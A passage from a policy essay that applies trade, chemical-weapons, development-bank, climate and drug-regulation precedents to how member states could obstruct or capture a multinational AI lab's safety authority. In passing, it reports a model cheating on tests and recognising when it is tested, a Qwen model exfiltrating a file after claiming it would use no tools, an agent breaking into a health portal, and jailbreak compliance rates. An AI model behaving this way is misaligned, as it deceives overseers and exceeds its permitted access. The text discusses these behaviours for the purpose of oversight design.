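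The hormones case shows that a state can be inconsistent without being protectionist. The European Communities, as the EU was known in WTO law, banned growth hormones for cattle but allowed two antibacterial drugs that also made pigs grow faster. The panel found that this difference breached Article 5.5. The Appellate Body agreed that the difference was unjustified but reversed the finding because it saw genuine public anxiety about hormones rather than a plan to protect European farmers. The ban still broke Article 5.1 because the scientific studies the Communities relied on did not support it. In the lab, a state might likewise object to one kind of model and ignore a similar one because its voters fear the first, which would be a poor basis for a veto but not obstruction.

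*Japan – Apples* limits the use of scientific doubt. Japan required orchard inspections and buffer zones to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. About two centuries of research indicated that ripe, healthy-looking apples were very unlikely to spread it. Japan argued that it could at least act provisionally under Article 5.7. The judges disagreed because that article covers cases where there is too little evidence to assess a risk, and doubt that remains despite ample evidence does not meet that test.

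*EC – Biotech* is the closest match to the lab's repeated rounds of testing. In June 1999 five European governments declared that they would hold up new approvals of genetically modified crops until there were stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The Communities never formally adopted a moratorium, but approvals stopped. The panel found undue delay without deciding whether the crops were safe, and it did not accept pending legislation or a general wish for caution as an excuse. A safety authority could likewise find that a state has delayed unduly before it knows whether the model is dangerous.

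Korea's case gives less reason to hope that such tests will reliably catch obstruction. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Korea required extra tests on Japanese food and later banned 28 fishery products from eight prefectures. According to the WTO's *Korea* (2019), the panel accepted that the 2011 tests and some of the 2012 bans were no stricter than necessary when adopted, but found that Korea had kept them for too long. The Appellate Body reversed most of the panel's findings. CGTN's *South Korea WTO appeal succeeds in Japanese Fukushima food dispute* notes that the appeal dealt only with how the panel had read the rules, not with how contaminated the food was. Korea had defined its level of protection partly as a maximum annual dose of radiation and partly in words, including a dose "as low as reasonably achievable". In the Appellate Body's view, the panel had concentrated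 on the numerical limit and neglected the verbal criteria. The measures were still in force when So's *Korea* (2020) reviewed the case.

Vague wording helps a state that wants to impose restrictions. If the lab's board promised to keep risk "as low as reasonably achievable", that state could always argue that one more round of tests was achievable. It is easier to hold a state to a written figure, even if everyone knows that the estimates behind it are rough.

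### Questions for a veto request

The trade rules translate into four questions that the authority could put to any state that files a veto request.

| Question | Trade rule | What would count against the request |
|---|---|---|
| What is the hazard, how would it cause harm, and why does it exceed the risk that the board has accepted? | Article 5.1 | The state has no written assessment, or its draft supported approval and its final version opposes it without new evidence |
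| Is the state equally strict with its own companies and agencies? | Articles 2.3 and 5.5 | A domestic company sells a similar model to the same kinds of users without the test that the state demands |
| Would a lighter measure do? | Article 5.6 | The state wants a refusal, although releasing the model to fewer users or without internet access would meet the board's standard |
| What result would settle the matter, and by when? | Article 5.7 and Annex C | The state names no decisive test, or names a new one each time the model passes |

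The state opposing the software model would struggle with at least three of these questions. It could describe the hazard, but its domestic company's model might also underperform deliberately, and the state has not asked for the same tests on that model. It has not explained why a limited release would be too risky, and it keeps changing the evidence it asks for. As in the salmon case, no single answer would prove obstruction, but together the answers would justify rejecting the request.

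Annex C also requires an authority that finds an application incomplete to tell the applicant about all the deficiencies, and to explain any delay if asked. When a product changes after inspection, the new check may cover only what is needed to show that it still meets the rules. If the lab adopted this rule, the second and third rounds of testing would examine what the update had changed instead of starting again.

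The four questions apply to states and should not replace the safety case, so the authority's members may still refuse because of their own doubts. A state that expects to fail the questions can exploit this by skipping the formal request and quietly persuading two members to present its doubts as their own. The questions work best if members also have to record their contacts with governments.

### Where the comparison with trade law breaks down

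Judges could compare salmon with bait herring because scientists knew which diseases each fish might carry, but nobody can yet compare two frontier models in this way with much confidence. Almost every hazard that a state might raise would therefore meet Article 5.7's condition of insufficient evidence, and an exception in trade law would become the normal case in the lab. The main protection against misuse would then have to be the requirement to look for the missing evidence and review the measure.

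Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether a state is being equally strict. A WTO panel can look up which fish a country imports, but the lab's authority could not see inside a member state's military AI programme, and the state could refuse to discuss it. The SPS agreement lets states withhold some confidential information. The authority could count a refusal against the state's request, but that would be unfair to a state that had a real safety concern and also had secrets to protect.

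Trade disputes are also too slow. The quickest of the five took 21 months, by which time the lab would probably have replaced the model in question. Governments already make security decisions about AI much faster. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, from the company's two newest models, so Anthropic took them offline for everybody. Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that the order arrived on a Friday in mid-June and that the department lifted it on 30 June. No trade panel could have been appointed in that time.

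In a trade dispute, the contested measure normally stays in force until the ruling, and a state that loses must change its rules but does not pay for sales others lost in the meantime. Copying this arrangement at the lab would reward obstruction, since a state could lose every case and still delay the work. Letting work continue during the dispute would be worse if the objection were sound, because a model might escape or be stolen before the ruling, and the authority could not recall a stolen model. Trade judges rarely face this choice, because they can still order a country to open its market after a delay.

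The lab can reasonably ask more of an objecting state than the WTO asks of a state that protects its own territory, because a veto would stop the work for all nine states, while Australia's salmon ban applied only to Australia. A state that worries about how a model will behave in its own hospitals can keep the model out of them. Only a hazard that could cross borders, such as theft or escape of the model, justifies stopping the work for everyone.

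### The danger of silencing a real alarm

The first evidence of a new danger is often weak. An engineer in one member state might notice a few strange log entries suggesting that a model can tell when it is being tested, long before anyone could write a respectable risk assessment. Such a warning could easily fail to satisfy four demanding questions. The state raising the objection might also have a commercial interest in the resulting delay and still be right about the danger.

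Under trade law, a country that had studied the risk properly could stay cautious. The Appellate Body accepted in the hormones case that a government may act in good faith on a minority scientific view, provided it comes from qualified and respected sources. Losing a case also does not force a state to give up strict protection. After losing over salmon, Australia lifted its ban in July 1999 and wrote new import rules, which Canada also challenged. Taylor (2000), in *The WTO Panel Decision on Australia's Salmon Import Guidelines*, reports that a second panel accepted all but one provision, and argues that the SPS agreement leaves enough room to protect health. Australia and Canada settled the remaining point in May 2000. But the dispute lasted more than four and a half years, and the lab might have only a few days to respond to its strange log entries.

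*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* proposes limiting vetoes to triggers defined in advance, such as a credible military use, and combining them with collective decisions, a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. It acknowledges that hostile actors might still capture the veto. Triggers defined in advance make abuse harder, but they are least useful against dangers that nobody foresaw, which may be the ones that matter most with frontier AI.

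Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the two problems. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm it would cause, and q the chance that the proposed study would reveal the hazard in time to prevent it. If C is the cost of the delay, the study is worth its cost when:

**p × q × H > C**

If p is one in 10,000, H is 1,000,000 and q is one half, the study is worth up to 50, so even an unlikely hazard can justify a substantial pause. A state that wants to obstruct can exploit this, because it can always describe a harm large enough to outweigh any delay. It has much less freedom to exaggerate q. For example, a state might say it fears that the model cheats on its tests, and ask for another round of the same tests. A model that cheated the first time would most likely cheat again, so q is close to zero, and the delay would achieve almost nothing even if the fear were justified.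 Examining the model's internals for signs that it recognises a test might have a better chance of detecting the cheating.

A fair authority could therefore ask little of a state that wants a short pause, as long as the state names a study with a real chance of revealing the hazard. It should ask for more with each extension. This rule would make it hard for an obstructing state to prolong a pause much beyond its first eight weeks, at little loss to a sincere one. It would still fail if the danger was real but nobody knew how to test for it.

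### Charges of protectionism in AI

AI companies and governments have already accused one another of using safety for commercial advantage. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September 2026, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of trying to form a "cartel". He accepted that AI is risky and needs guardrails, but objected to letting a few dominant companies write the rules for everyone else and decide how fast the technology should advance. He compared them with Europe's car makers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were complex, safety-critical machines, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

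After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the US government to loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could work together on safety, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called this a red flag. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wanted the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry. The labs can answer that they have most of the money, specialists and computing power needed to test the most powerful systems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made this argument for an industry-funded standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

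Gomez's historical examples show that companies have used safety arguments to keep competitors out, but not that the American labs are doing so now. A slowdown would also restrict the companies that asked for it, unlike Australia's treatment of salmon. But equal rules might still favour the large American labs, much as Peltzman says drug law favours large firms. Cohere also has its own interests. It sells models to governments and businesses that do not want to depend on Silicon Valley, and after the Commerce Department's order in June its chief AI officer reported a "huge number of inbounds" from worried customers.

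The dispute between these companies could easily become one between member states. Observer describes Cohere as Canada's national AI champion and reports that it has agreed to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha, in a deal valuing the combined company at roughly $20 billion. Forethought's plan would make Canada and Germany founders, stop frontier training outside the project, and give the work to a contractor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Both governments would then have the same company to protect. If the founders' condition applied, they would need only two more founders to block the choice of contractor.

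Cohere has also made safety claims against a competitor. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, reports that a new Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba tried to send a diagnostic file to a storage site in Beijing from a closed test environment, just after stating in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. This would be a serious fault in a model that companies run on their own servers to keep their data private. Cohere, as a competitor, stands to benefit from the finding. That doesn't justify ignoring the result, but it is a reason to have someone else repeat the test on both companies' models.

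Governments that test foreign models also face the suspicion that they are using safety against a rival. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary cited the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Critics such as Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, replied that the evaluation had turned ordinary weaknesses of open models into a security scare.

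The agency could defend its consistency because it ran the same tests on American models, including one with openly available weights. Its independence is easier to question. The Commerce Department promotes American industry and had asked the agency to help secure American dominance in AI standards. The measurements therefore deserve more trust than the conclusion officials drew from them. If a member state's institute brought results like these to the joint lab to support a veto request, the safety authority should rerun the tests itself and include that state's own models.

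## How a member state can keep the authority away from its own priorities

A member state that wants the safety authority to refuse a model has to give reasons, and other governments can compare those reasons with its conduct elsewhere, as trade judges do. When a state shields its own priorities, other governments have less to examine, because it hides a test or its result instead of raising an objection.

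Suppose the nine-state lab has built a model that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, and one member state's armed forces are waiting for it. Their government expects the authority to reject the model if it examines it fully at the third checkpoint. The government could threaten the authority's head, rely on a member of the authority who hopes to return to the state's defence ministry, have the finding rewritten, or declare the model too secret for foreigners to test. Governments have used or tried each of these methods in existing organisations.

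### Removing the head

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states comply with the treaty banning those weapons. In 2000 its member states unanimously gave its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term, due to end in May 2005. Early in 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, began trying to remove him. A motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March, so the United States called for a special session of all members. On 22 April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The rules required two thirds of the votes cast and ignored abstentions, so fewer than half of the 98 states taking part were enough to remove him.

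The American government accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation's money, demoralising its staff and launching ill-considered initiatives. Bustani said it really objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the treaty. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors would have gone there while the United States was making its case for war. If he was right, the United States was protecting that case from inspectors whose findings might have undermined it.

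The Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, ruled for Bustani in *Judgment No. 2232* (July 2003). It held that member states could not end a fixed term whenever they liked, because that would leave officials vulnerable to political pressure. They could dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body. The Tribunal did not need to decide what had motivated the Americans. It set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term, plus €50,000 in moral damages.

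By the time of the ruling, Bustani had been out of office for almost 15 months and had been replaced. The ruling still helps the next honest official, who knows that dismissal need not mean financial ruin. It helps the organisation much less, because a state that wants to remove a director-general may consider a few years' salary a very good price.

Governors of national central banks in the EU have stronger protection. They can lose office only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job or are guilty of serious misconduct, and the EU's Court of Justice can overturn a dismissal. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau barred the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties during a bribery investigation. The Court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not produced enough evidence, and he returned to work. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him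 of bribery, which he denied, so the protection may have restored a corrupt official to his post.

The lab's treaty could keep the head in office until an independent tribunal has ruled on their removal, and give the tribunal perhaps sixty days. An incompetent head would then stay for two more months, which seems tolerable if the other four members can outvote them.

### Staff who expect to go home

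Many international bodies borrow staff from national governments, an arrangement called secondment. A seconded official knows that the home ministry will decide their next posting, and may try to please it without any threat or instruction.

A seconded official's job can depend on the home government. In 1983 Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet official on secondment to the United Nations in New York, applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from Soviet service. His UN supervisors thought highly of his work and wanted to keep him, but the UN let his contract run out that December. Its administrative tribunal upheld the decision, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice left that ruling in place. Other officials on secondment could see that they might lose their UN jobs if they broke with their governments.

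The usual safeguard is a ban on government instructions. The UN Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same wording, and the World Bank's founding articles require its staff to owe their duty entirely to the Bank. None of these clauses prevented the events described in this section. A ban gives an honest official a rule to cite when a minister calls with instructions, but it doesn't help when a government can influence the authority without giving any.

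Changing members' contracts should do more. The lab could employ the authority's members directly for a single long term, pay their pensions itself and bar them from government jobs for some years afterwards. These terms would make a government's favours worth less to a member, just as a ban on later jobs at the lab does for the lab's favours. They would also narrow the choice of candidates, because many of the people who understand military uses of AI work for governments and want to continue. The limits of the bans are documented, but we can only guess how much such contracts would change decisions.

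### Changing the finding before anyone reads it

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a great deal about their rankings. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, hired by the Bank, published *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

According to WilmerHale, China stood 85th in the draft of the 2018 edition, down from 78th the year before. Senior Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the ranking to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and other managers. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase and needed China's support. Kim's staff asked the research team what would happen if it changed the method, for instance by adding data from Hong Kong. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser then pressed for changes to particular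 figures, WilmerHale found. The team altered scores for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes, and the published report put China 78th.

In the 2020 edition, the team changed Saudi Arabia's figures after a senior official told it to find a way to keep Jordan from ranking first among the most improved economies. Saudi Arabia ranked first instead. It was paying the Bank for advisory work, and WilmerHale thought the change was partly a reward for the country's importance to the Bank. WilmerHale found no sign that the president's office was involved in this change.

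Georgieva, by then head of the International Monetary Fund, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. Shanta Devarajan, who had overseen the 2018 report, said publicly that she had asked him to make sure the Chinese figures were right and had never pressed him to falsify them. The Fund's executive board reviewed the matter in October 2021 and found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. Her conduct therefore remains in dispute. There is much less doubt that the figures changed, because the Bank had already published corrections in December 2020 that put China back to 85th.

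In the Chinese case, state pressure reached the analysts through management, which combined the two routes of capture. According to WilmerHale, Chinese officials complained to the Bank's leaders, who wanted China's money for the Bank and dealt with the research team themselves. A log of the team's contacts with governments might have been blank. In the lab, a minister could likewise complain to the director-general about a test of the network-attack model, and the authority would hear only that the test was holding up the schedule. A useful register would therefore have to cover the director-general's contacts with governments as well as the authority's own.

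It would also help to fix the finding before management or any state sees it. The authority could file each test log and its first written conclusion with all nine states at the same moment, and add any correction as a separate, signed entry. The altered Chinese ranking appeared in October 2017, but the Bank did not suspend the report until August 2020, after staff had raised concerns internally that June. With the draft on file elsewhere, somebody could have spotted the seven-place jump in a day. (What protects the staff who raise such concerns is a separate problem.)

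The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) lets governments openly change the summaries of its reports. Scientists write long assessment reports and draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates then approve line by line, by consensus, with the scientists in the room. At the Berlin session of April 2014, which dealt with ways of cutting emissions, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. Several middle-income countries feared the grouping would support demands for them to do more. Delegates also cut much of the section on international cooperation.

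Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on that subject, protested in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that delegates had treated text as unacceptable if it conflicted with their positions in climate negotiations. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. *Political implications of data presentation* (2014), by Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha, who also helped write the assessment, is less critical of the delegates. It argues that sorting countries by income is itself a choice with political consequences, so the objections were not simply politics intruding on science.

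The argument for line-by-line approval is that a minister cannot easily dismiss a finding that the ministry's own delegate accepted. Berlin also appears to have been unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach et al., 2016) compared drafts with final texts and found that government review and approval usually made the summaries longer, by 17% to 53% in recent assessments. Summaries shrank when the subject was highly sensitive and delegates could not agree. This exception matters for a safety authority because its most important findings would often be sensitive.

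Berlin is also the best evidence for publishing unedited findings. The delegates could not rewrite the underlying chapters, so the deleted material survived there and in the scientists' technical summary. Anyone could compare the versions, and Stavins could show exactly what the delegates had cut. But the omission still partly worked, because far more people read the edited summary.

The lab could keep most of the benefit of approval by putting its planned response to a risk and the authority's estimate of that risk in separate documents. Governments would negotiate the response, but the estimate would be filed exactly as the authority's members wrote it. States could attach comments to the estimate. If the estimate required consensus, any one of the nine governments could block unwelcome findings.

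### Refusing access on security grounds

If an authority never sees a model, it has no findings about that model to edit. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, came close to this position in September 2026. The institute tests frontier models before release under voluntary agreements with the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to compel access.

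The first sign of trouble came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations but not to the British institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had access to the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

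On 24 September, Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge broke the news that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). One of their sources, a senior administration official, said the aim was to make American systems secure before sharing the models with partners, and added that the companies were American and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

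The security reason is credible. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives a head start to whoever has it first, and the British institute belongs to a foreign government, though a friendly one. Politico's story also came a day after Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. But the official's other reason, that the companies are American, supports a claim to go first and has no bearing on danger. British officials had already told the Financial Times, according to ITPro, that the Mythos decision pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The public evidence supports the security motive but does not rule out the other one.

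Outsiders will find it hard to settle the question, because much of the American process is secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models. Gizmodo also reported doubts about whether the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation could still share its evaluations with the public.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so companies could again give the institute early access without angering the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the interval between the Politico and Telegraph stories, but Anthropic had been withholding Mythos 5.1 for longer than that. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who credited a gathering of ministers and technology executives hosted by King Charles III, according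 to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that spokespeople for President Trump did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change.

On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. So the practical change was that Washington no longer objected. The agreements remained voluntary, and Britain gained no right it could enforce next time. Narayan seemed to know this, telling Bloomberg that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

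The 17-day interruption shows how little a state has to do to disrupt access that depends on goodwill, though one interruption does not amount to capture. The joint lab's authority would be better placed because it would work inside the lab, but the state that hosts the datacentres could disrupt its access in a similar way. An order like the one that barred foreigners from Anthropic's models in June could cut off the authority's foreign members from the model without removing any of their formal powers.

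A treaty right of access is the obvious remedy, but such rights have a mixed record. The chemical weapons treaty obliges members to accept inspections, though they may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. But the 1998 law that implements the treaty in the United States lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. States can also reject individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced group there, as its safeguards agreement allowed. If the authority's members needed security clearances from the host state, that state could remove an awkward member by cancelling a clearance.

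The illustrative lab's burden of proof is a stronger protection. If the host state will not let the authority test the network-attack model, the safety case is incomplete and the model does not pass the checkpoint, so a state that wants approval has a reason to allow the test. This works only while the state needs the lab's permission, and a government that could copy the model into its own military network would not need it. A host state could also use the rule to block a rival's model by refusing the authority access to it. The lab could prevent this by keeping a second testing site in another member state, but that would give spies a second place to steal the model from.

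## When all member states want faster approvals

Most protections against capture by a single state rely on the other eight, which can compare that state's veto request with its conduct at home or notice when somebody has changed a filed finding. If a rival AI programme outside the lab seems to be catching up, all nine governments may want the next approval quickly, leaving none to check the others. Lab management will want it quickly too, because it has its own deadlines.

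Nine governments that agree can still be wrong, because they do not bear the whole risk. The safety study discussed earlier was worth up to 50 because it might reveal a hazard in time. If people in the nine states would suffer a fifth of the harm, and their governments count only that fifth, the study is worth only 10 to them. If the delay means a loss of 30, every member will think the study is not worth the delay, although it would be for the world as a whole.

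### The European Medicines Agency in December 2020

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is the closest real example of a safety body that serves many governments wanting faster approvals. Its human medicines committee consists mainly of experts nominated by member states. The committee recommends whether to authorise a medicine, and the European Commission makes the formal decision.

On 2 December 2020 Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech covid-19 vaccine, while the EMA planned to finish its review by 29 December. Hungary and Poland were the first to call for a faster decision. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, said on 4 December that Brexit had made Britain "more able to take action", according to The National (2020). Germany's health minister, Jens Spahn, then said publicly that he wanted approval before Christmas. On 15 December the agency moved its meeting forward to 21 December.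 DW's *EU set to approve COVID vaccine by Christmas* (2020) reports that the change came "amid political pressure" and just after Britain and the United States had begun vaccinating.

Governments could also go around the agency. Britain had done so under an EU rule that lets any member state authorise an unlicensed medicine in an emergency. In January 2021, Hungary gave its own emergency approval to Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, which the EMA never recommended. A joint lab's safety authority would face a similar threat if a member state could take its money and researchers home and build the model there.

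The agency, however, attributed the new date to additional data from the manufacturers, according to Irish Examiner's *Coronavirus vaccine assessment brought forward by EU amid rising pressure*. In its notice of the new meeting, *Extraordinary meeting of the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP)* (2020), the European Medicines Agency promised to conclude on 21 December only "if possible" and kept 29 December in reserve. A few days later it also brought forward its review of Moderna's vaccine. Its director, Emer Cooke, credited the "incredible efforts" of the people doing the assessments, according to RAPS (2020).

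Hackers had meanwhile stolen documents from the review and sent them to journalists. The BMJ's *The EMA covid-19 data leak, and what it tells us about mRNA* (2021) cites an email of 23 November in which a senior official described a manufacturing problem. The vaccine works only if its mRNA is intact. About 78% of the mRNA was intact in the clinical trial batches, but only about 55% in the proposed commercial batches, and nobody yet knew why or what it meant for safety and efficacy. The agency filed two "major objections" with Pfizer. An email two days later said the latest batches were back at around 70–75%. Le Monde, which also saw the leaked material, reported in January 2021 that one official had described a tense call with the European Commission and expected trouble if the agency disappointed the Commission.

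The EMA said the individual emails were authentic but that the thieves had selected and rearranged material and added titles. It also said Pfizer had resolved the manufacturing problem by supplying more information. Canada's health department told The BMJ that Pfizer had changed its process and brought the commercial batches into line with the trial batches. But none of the regulators would disclose what percentage of intact mRNA they required, because they considered it commercially confidential.

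The public record shows that governments pressed the agency over its timetable and that the timetable changed. It also shows that the agency raised serious objections in private while ministers were growing impatient, which a captured agency would be less likely to do. But outsiders cannot check whether the agency relaxed its standard for intact mRNA, because they do not know what the standard was.

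The vaccine's later record supports the agency. In 2022 the EU replaced the conditional authorisation, which obliged the companies to keep supplying data, with a standard one. The best-known serious side effect, inflammation of the heart, affects at most about one recipient in 10,000. The main trial had vaccinated roughly 22,000 people, so it would have produced about two cases at most, too few to recognise as a pattern. Eight more days with the same data would not have revealed the risk. Waiting was also dangerous, because covid was killing roughly 3,000 people a day in the EU.

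A fast approval alone therefore doesn't prove capture. An agency that had given in to ministers could have been lucky with the vaccine, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the agency was independent.

### Approvals just before a deadline

American drug approval offers hundreds of cases for testing whether pressure for speed usually makes decisions worse, which a single case cannot show. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to complete most reviews by a deadline. If it misses too many deadlines, it risks losing the fees that pay its reviewers.

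In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In their first results, 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others later left the market for safety reasons or needed a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label.

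The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its deputy directors, Douglas Throckmorton, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after corrections, 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs had a serious problem, compared with 5% of 226 others. The gap shrank from nearly fivefold to threefold. That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors in the records could noticeably change the result.

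A larger, later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), first examined whether deadlines changed the timing of decisions, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1950 and 2008. An urgent drug with a six-month deadline that was still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed. When the deadline for ordinary drugs moved from twelve months to ten, the peak moved with it, which is good evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

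Carpenter and colleagues then looked at the later safety of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, the drug's novelty and its maker's experience. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The paper suggests that reviewers hurried the last stage, when they should have been settling label warnings and risk-management plans. It also explains that an agency might accept this trade because a missed deadline is obvious and soon costs money, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

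*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, argues that the 2012 analysis contains clear data errors and omits obvious alternative explanations, and that correcting both leaves the relationship neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli also worked with Begosh, Goldsmith and others on *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, which compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This result is compatible with Carpenter's, because the fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have improved the average decision even if last-minute decisions got worse.

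*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although nobody had imposed these deadlines. Drugs approved in these surges had significantly more adverse effects, including deaths. This independent evidence makes a link between haste and harm more believable, though the size of the American effect is still in dispute.

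If the nine-state lab's safety authority loses money or standing whenever it is late, it has a reason to approve a model it has not finished examining. A deadline for giving a reasoned answer would do less damage than a deadline for approval, provided that the authority can answer that the evidence is still incomplete. Extra evaluators would also help. The 2008 study recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times.

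Cohen and colleagues suggest giving some approvals from busy periods a second review before they become final, according to a Cato Institute research brief. The lab could do this with any model the authority approves in the last days before a summit or a funding vote. The second review would have to come before the lab releases the model's weights, because the lab could not get them back.

### Political deadlines at the American nuclear regulator

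The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shows what can happen when nearly everyone in charge of a regulator wants it to move faster. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with bipartisan support, partly to speed up reactor licensing. President Trump went much further on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. It directed the Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12, with extensions only where the applicant was at fault. Caps on the fees the Commission can charge for staff hours would enforce the deadlines, so delay would cost the regulator money, as it does at the FDA. The order also required the Commission to revise its rules wholesale by November 2026.

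Trump argued that the Commission had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without regard for the cost, and that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He added in another order that day that 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017 used designs from two foreign countries. Part of this argument deserves a serious answer. A regulator may well be too cautious when people blame it for an accident but seldom for a power station that nobody built, even if a coal plant runs in its place and pollutes the air.

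Three weeks later, Trump dismissed commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

Reviews have become faster since then. In December 2025 the Commission's staff completed the safety review of a new type of reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months instead of the 27 originally planned, and the commissioners approved construction in March 2026. TerraPower had consulted the staff for years before applying, so the early finish doesn't show that the staff skipped anything. The plant is unlikely to operate before about 2030, so there is no safety record yet to settle the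 argument. Staff who disagree with a decision can still formally record their objections.

The new deadlines are mostly open political control, since the President announced his priorities in a signed order that anyone can criticise. Hanson's dismissal is more worrying for the Commission's judgement of risk, because the remaining commissioners have to guess which technical opinion might get them dismissed too. If all nine states of a joint lab wanted speed, they could put similar pressure on its safety authority. Requiring a two-thirds vote for dismissal would not protect the authority's members, because the nine states would have all the votes. Requiring an independent tribunal to find serious misconduct would still protect them unless the states changed the treaty.

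### Rivals in the safety rules of AI companies

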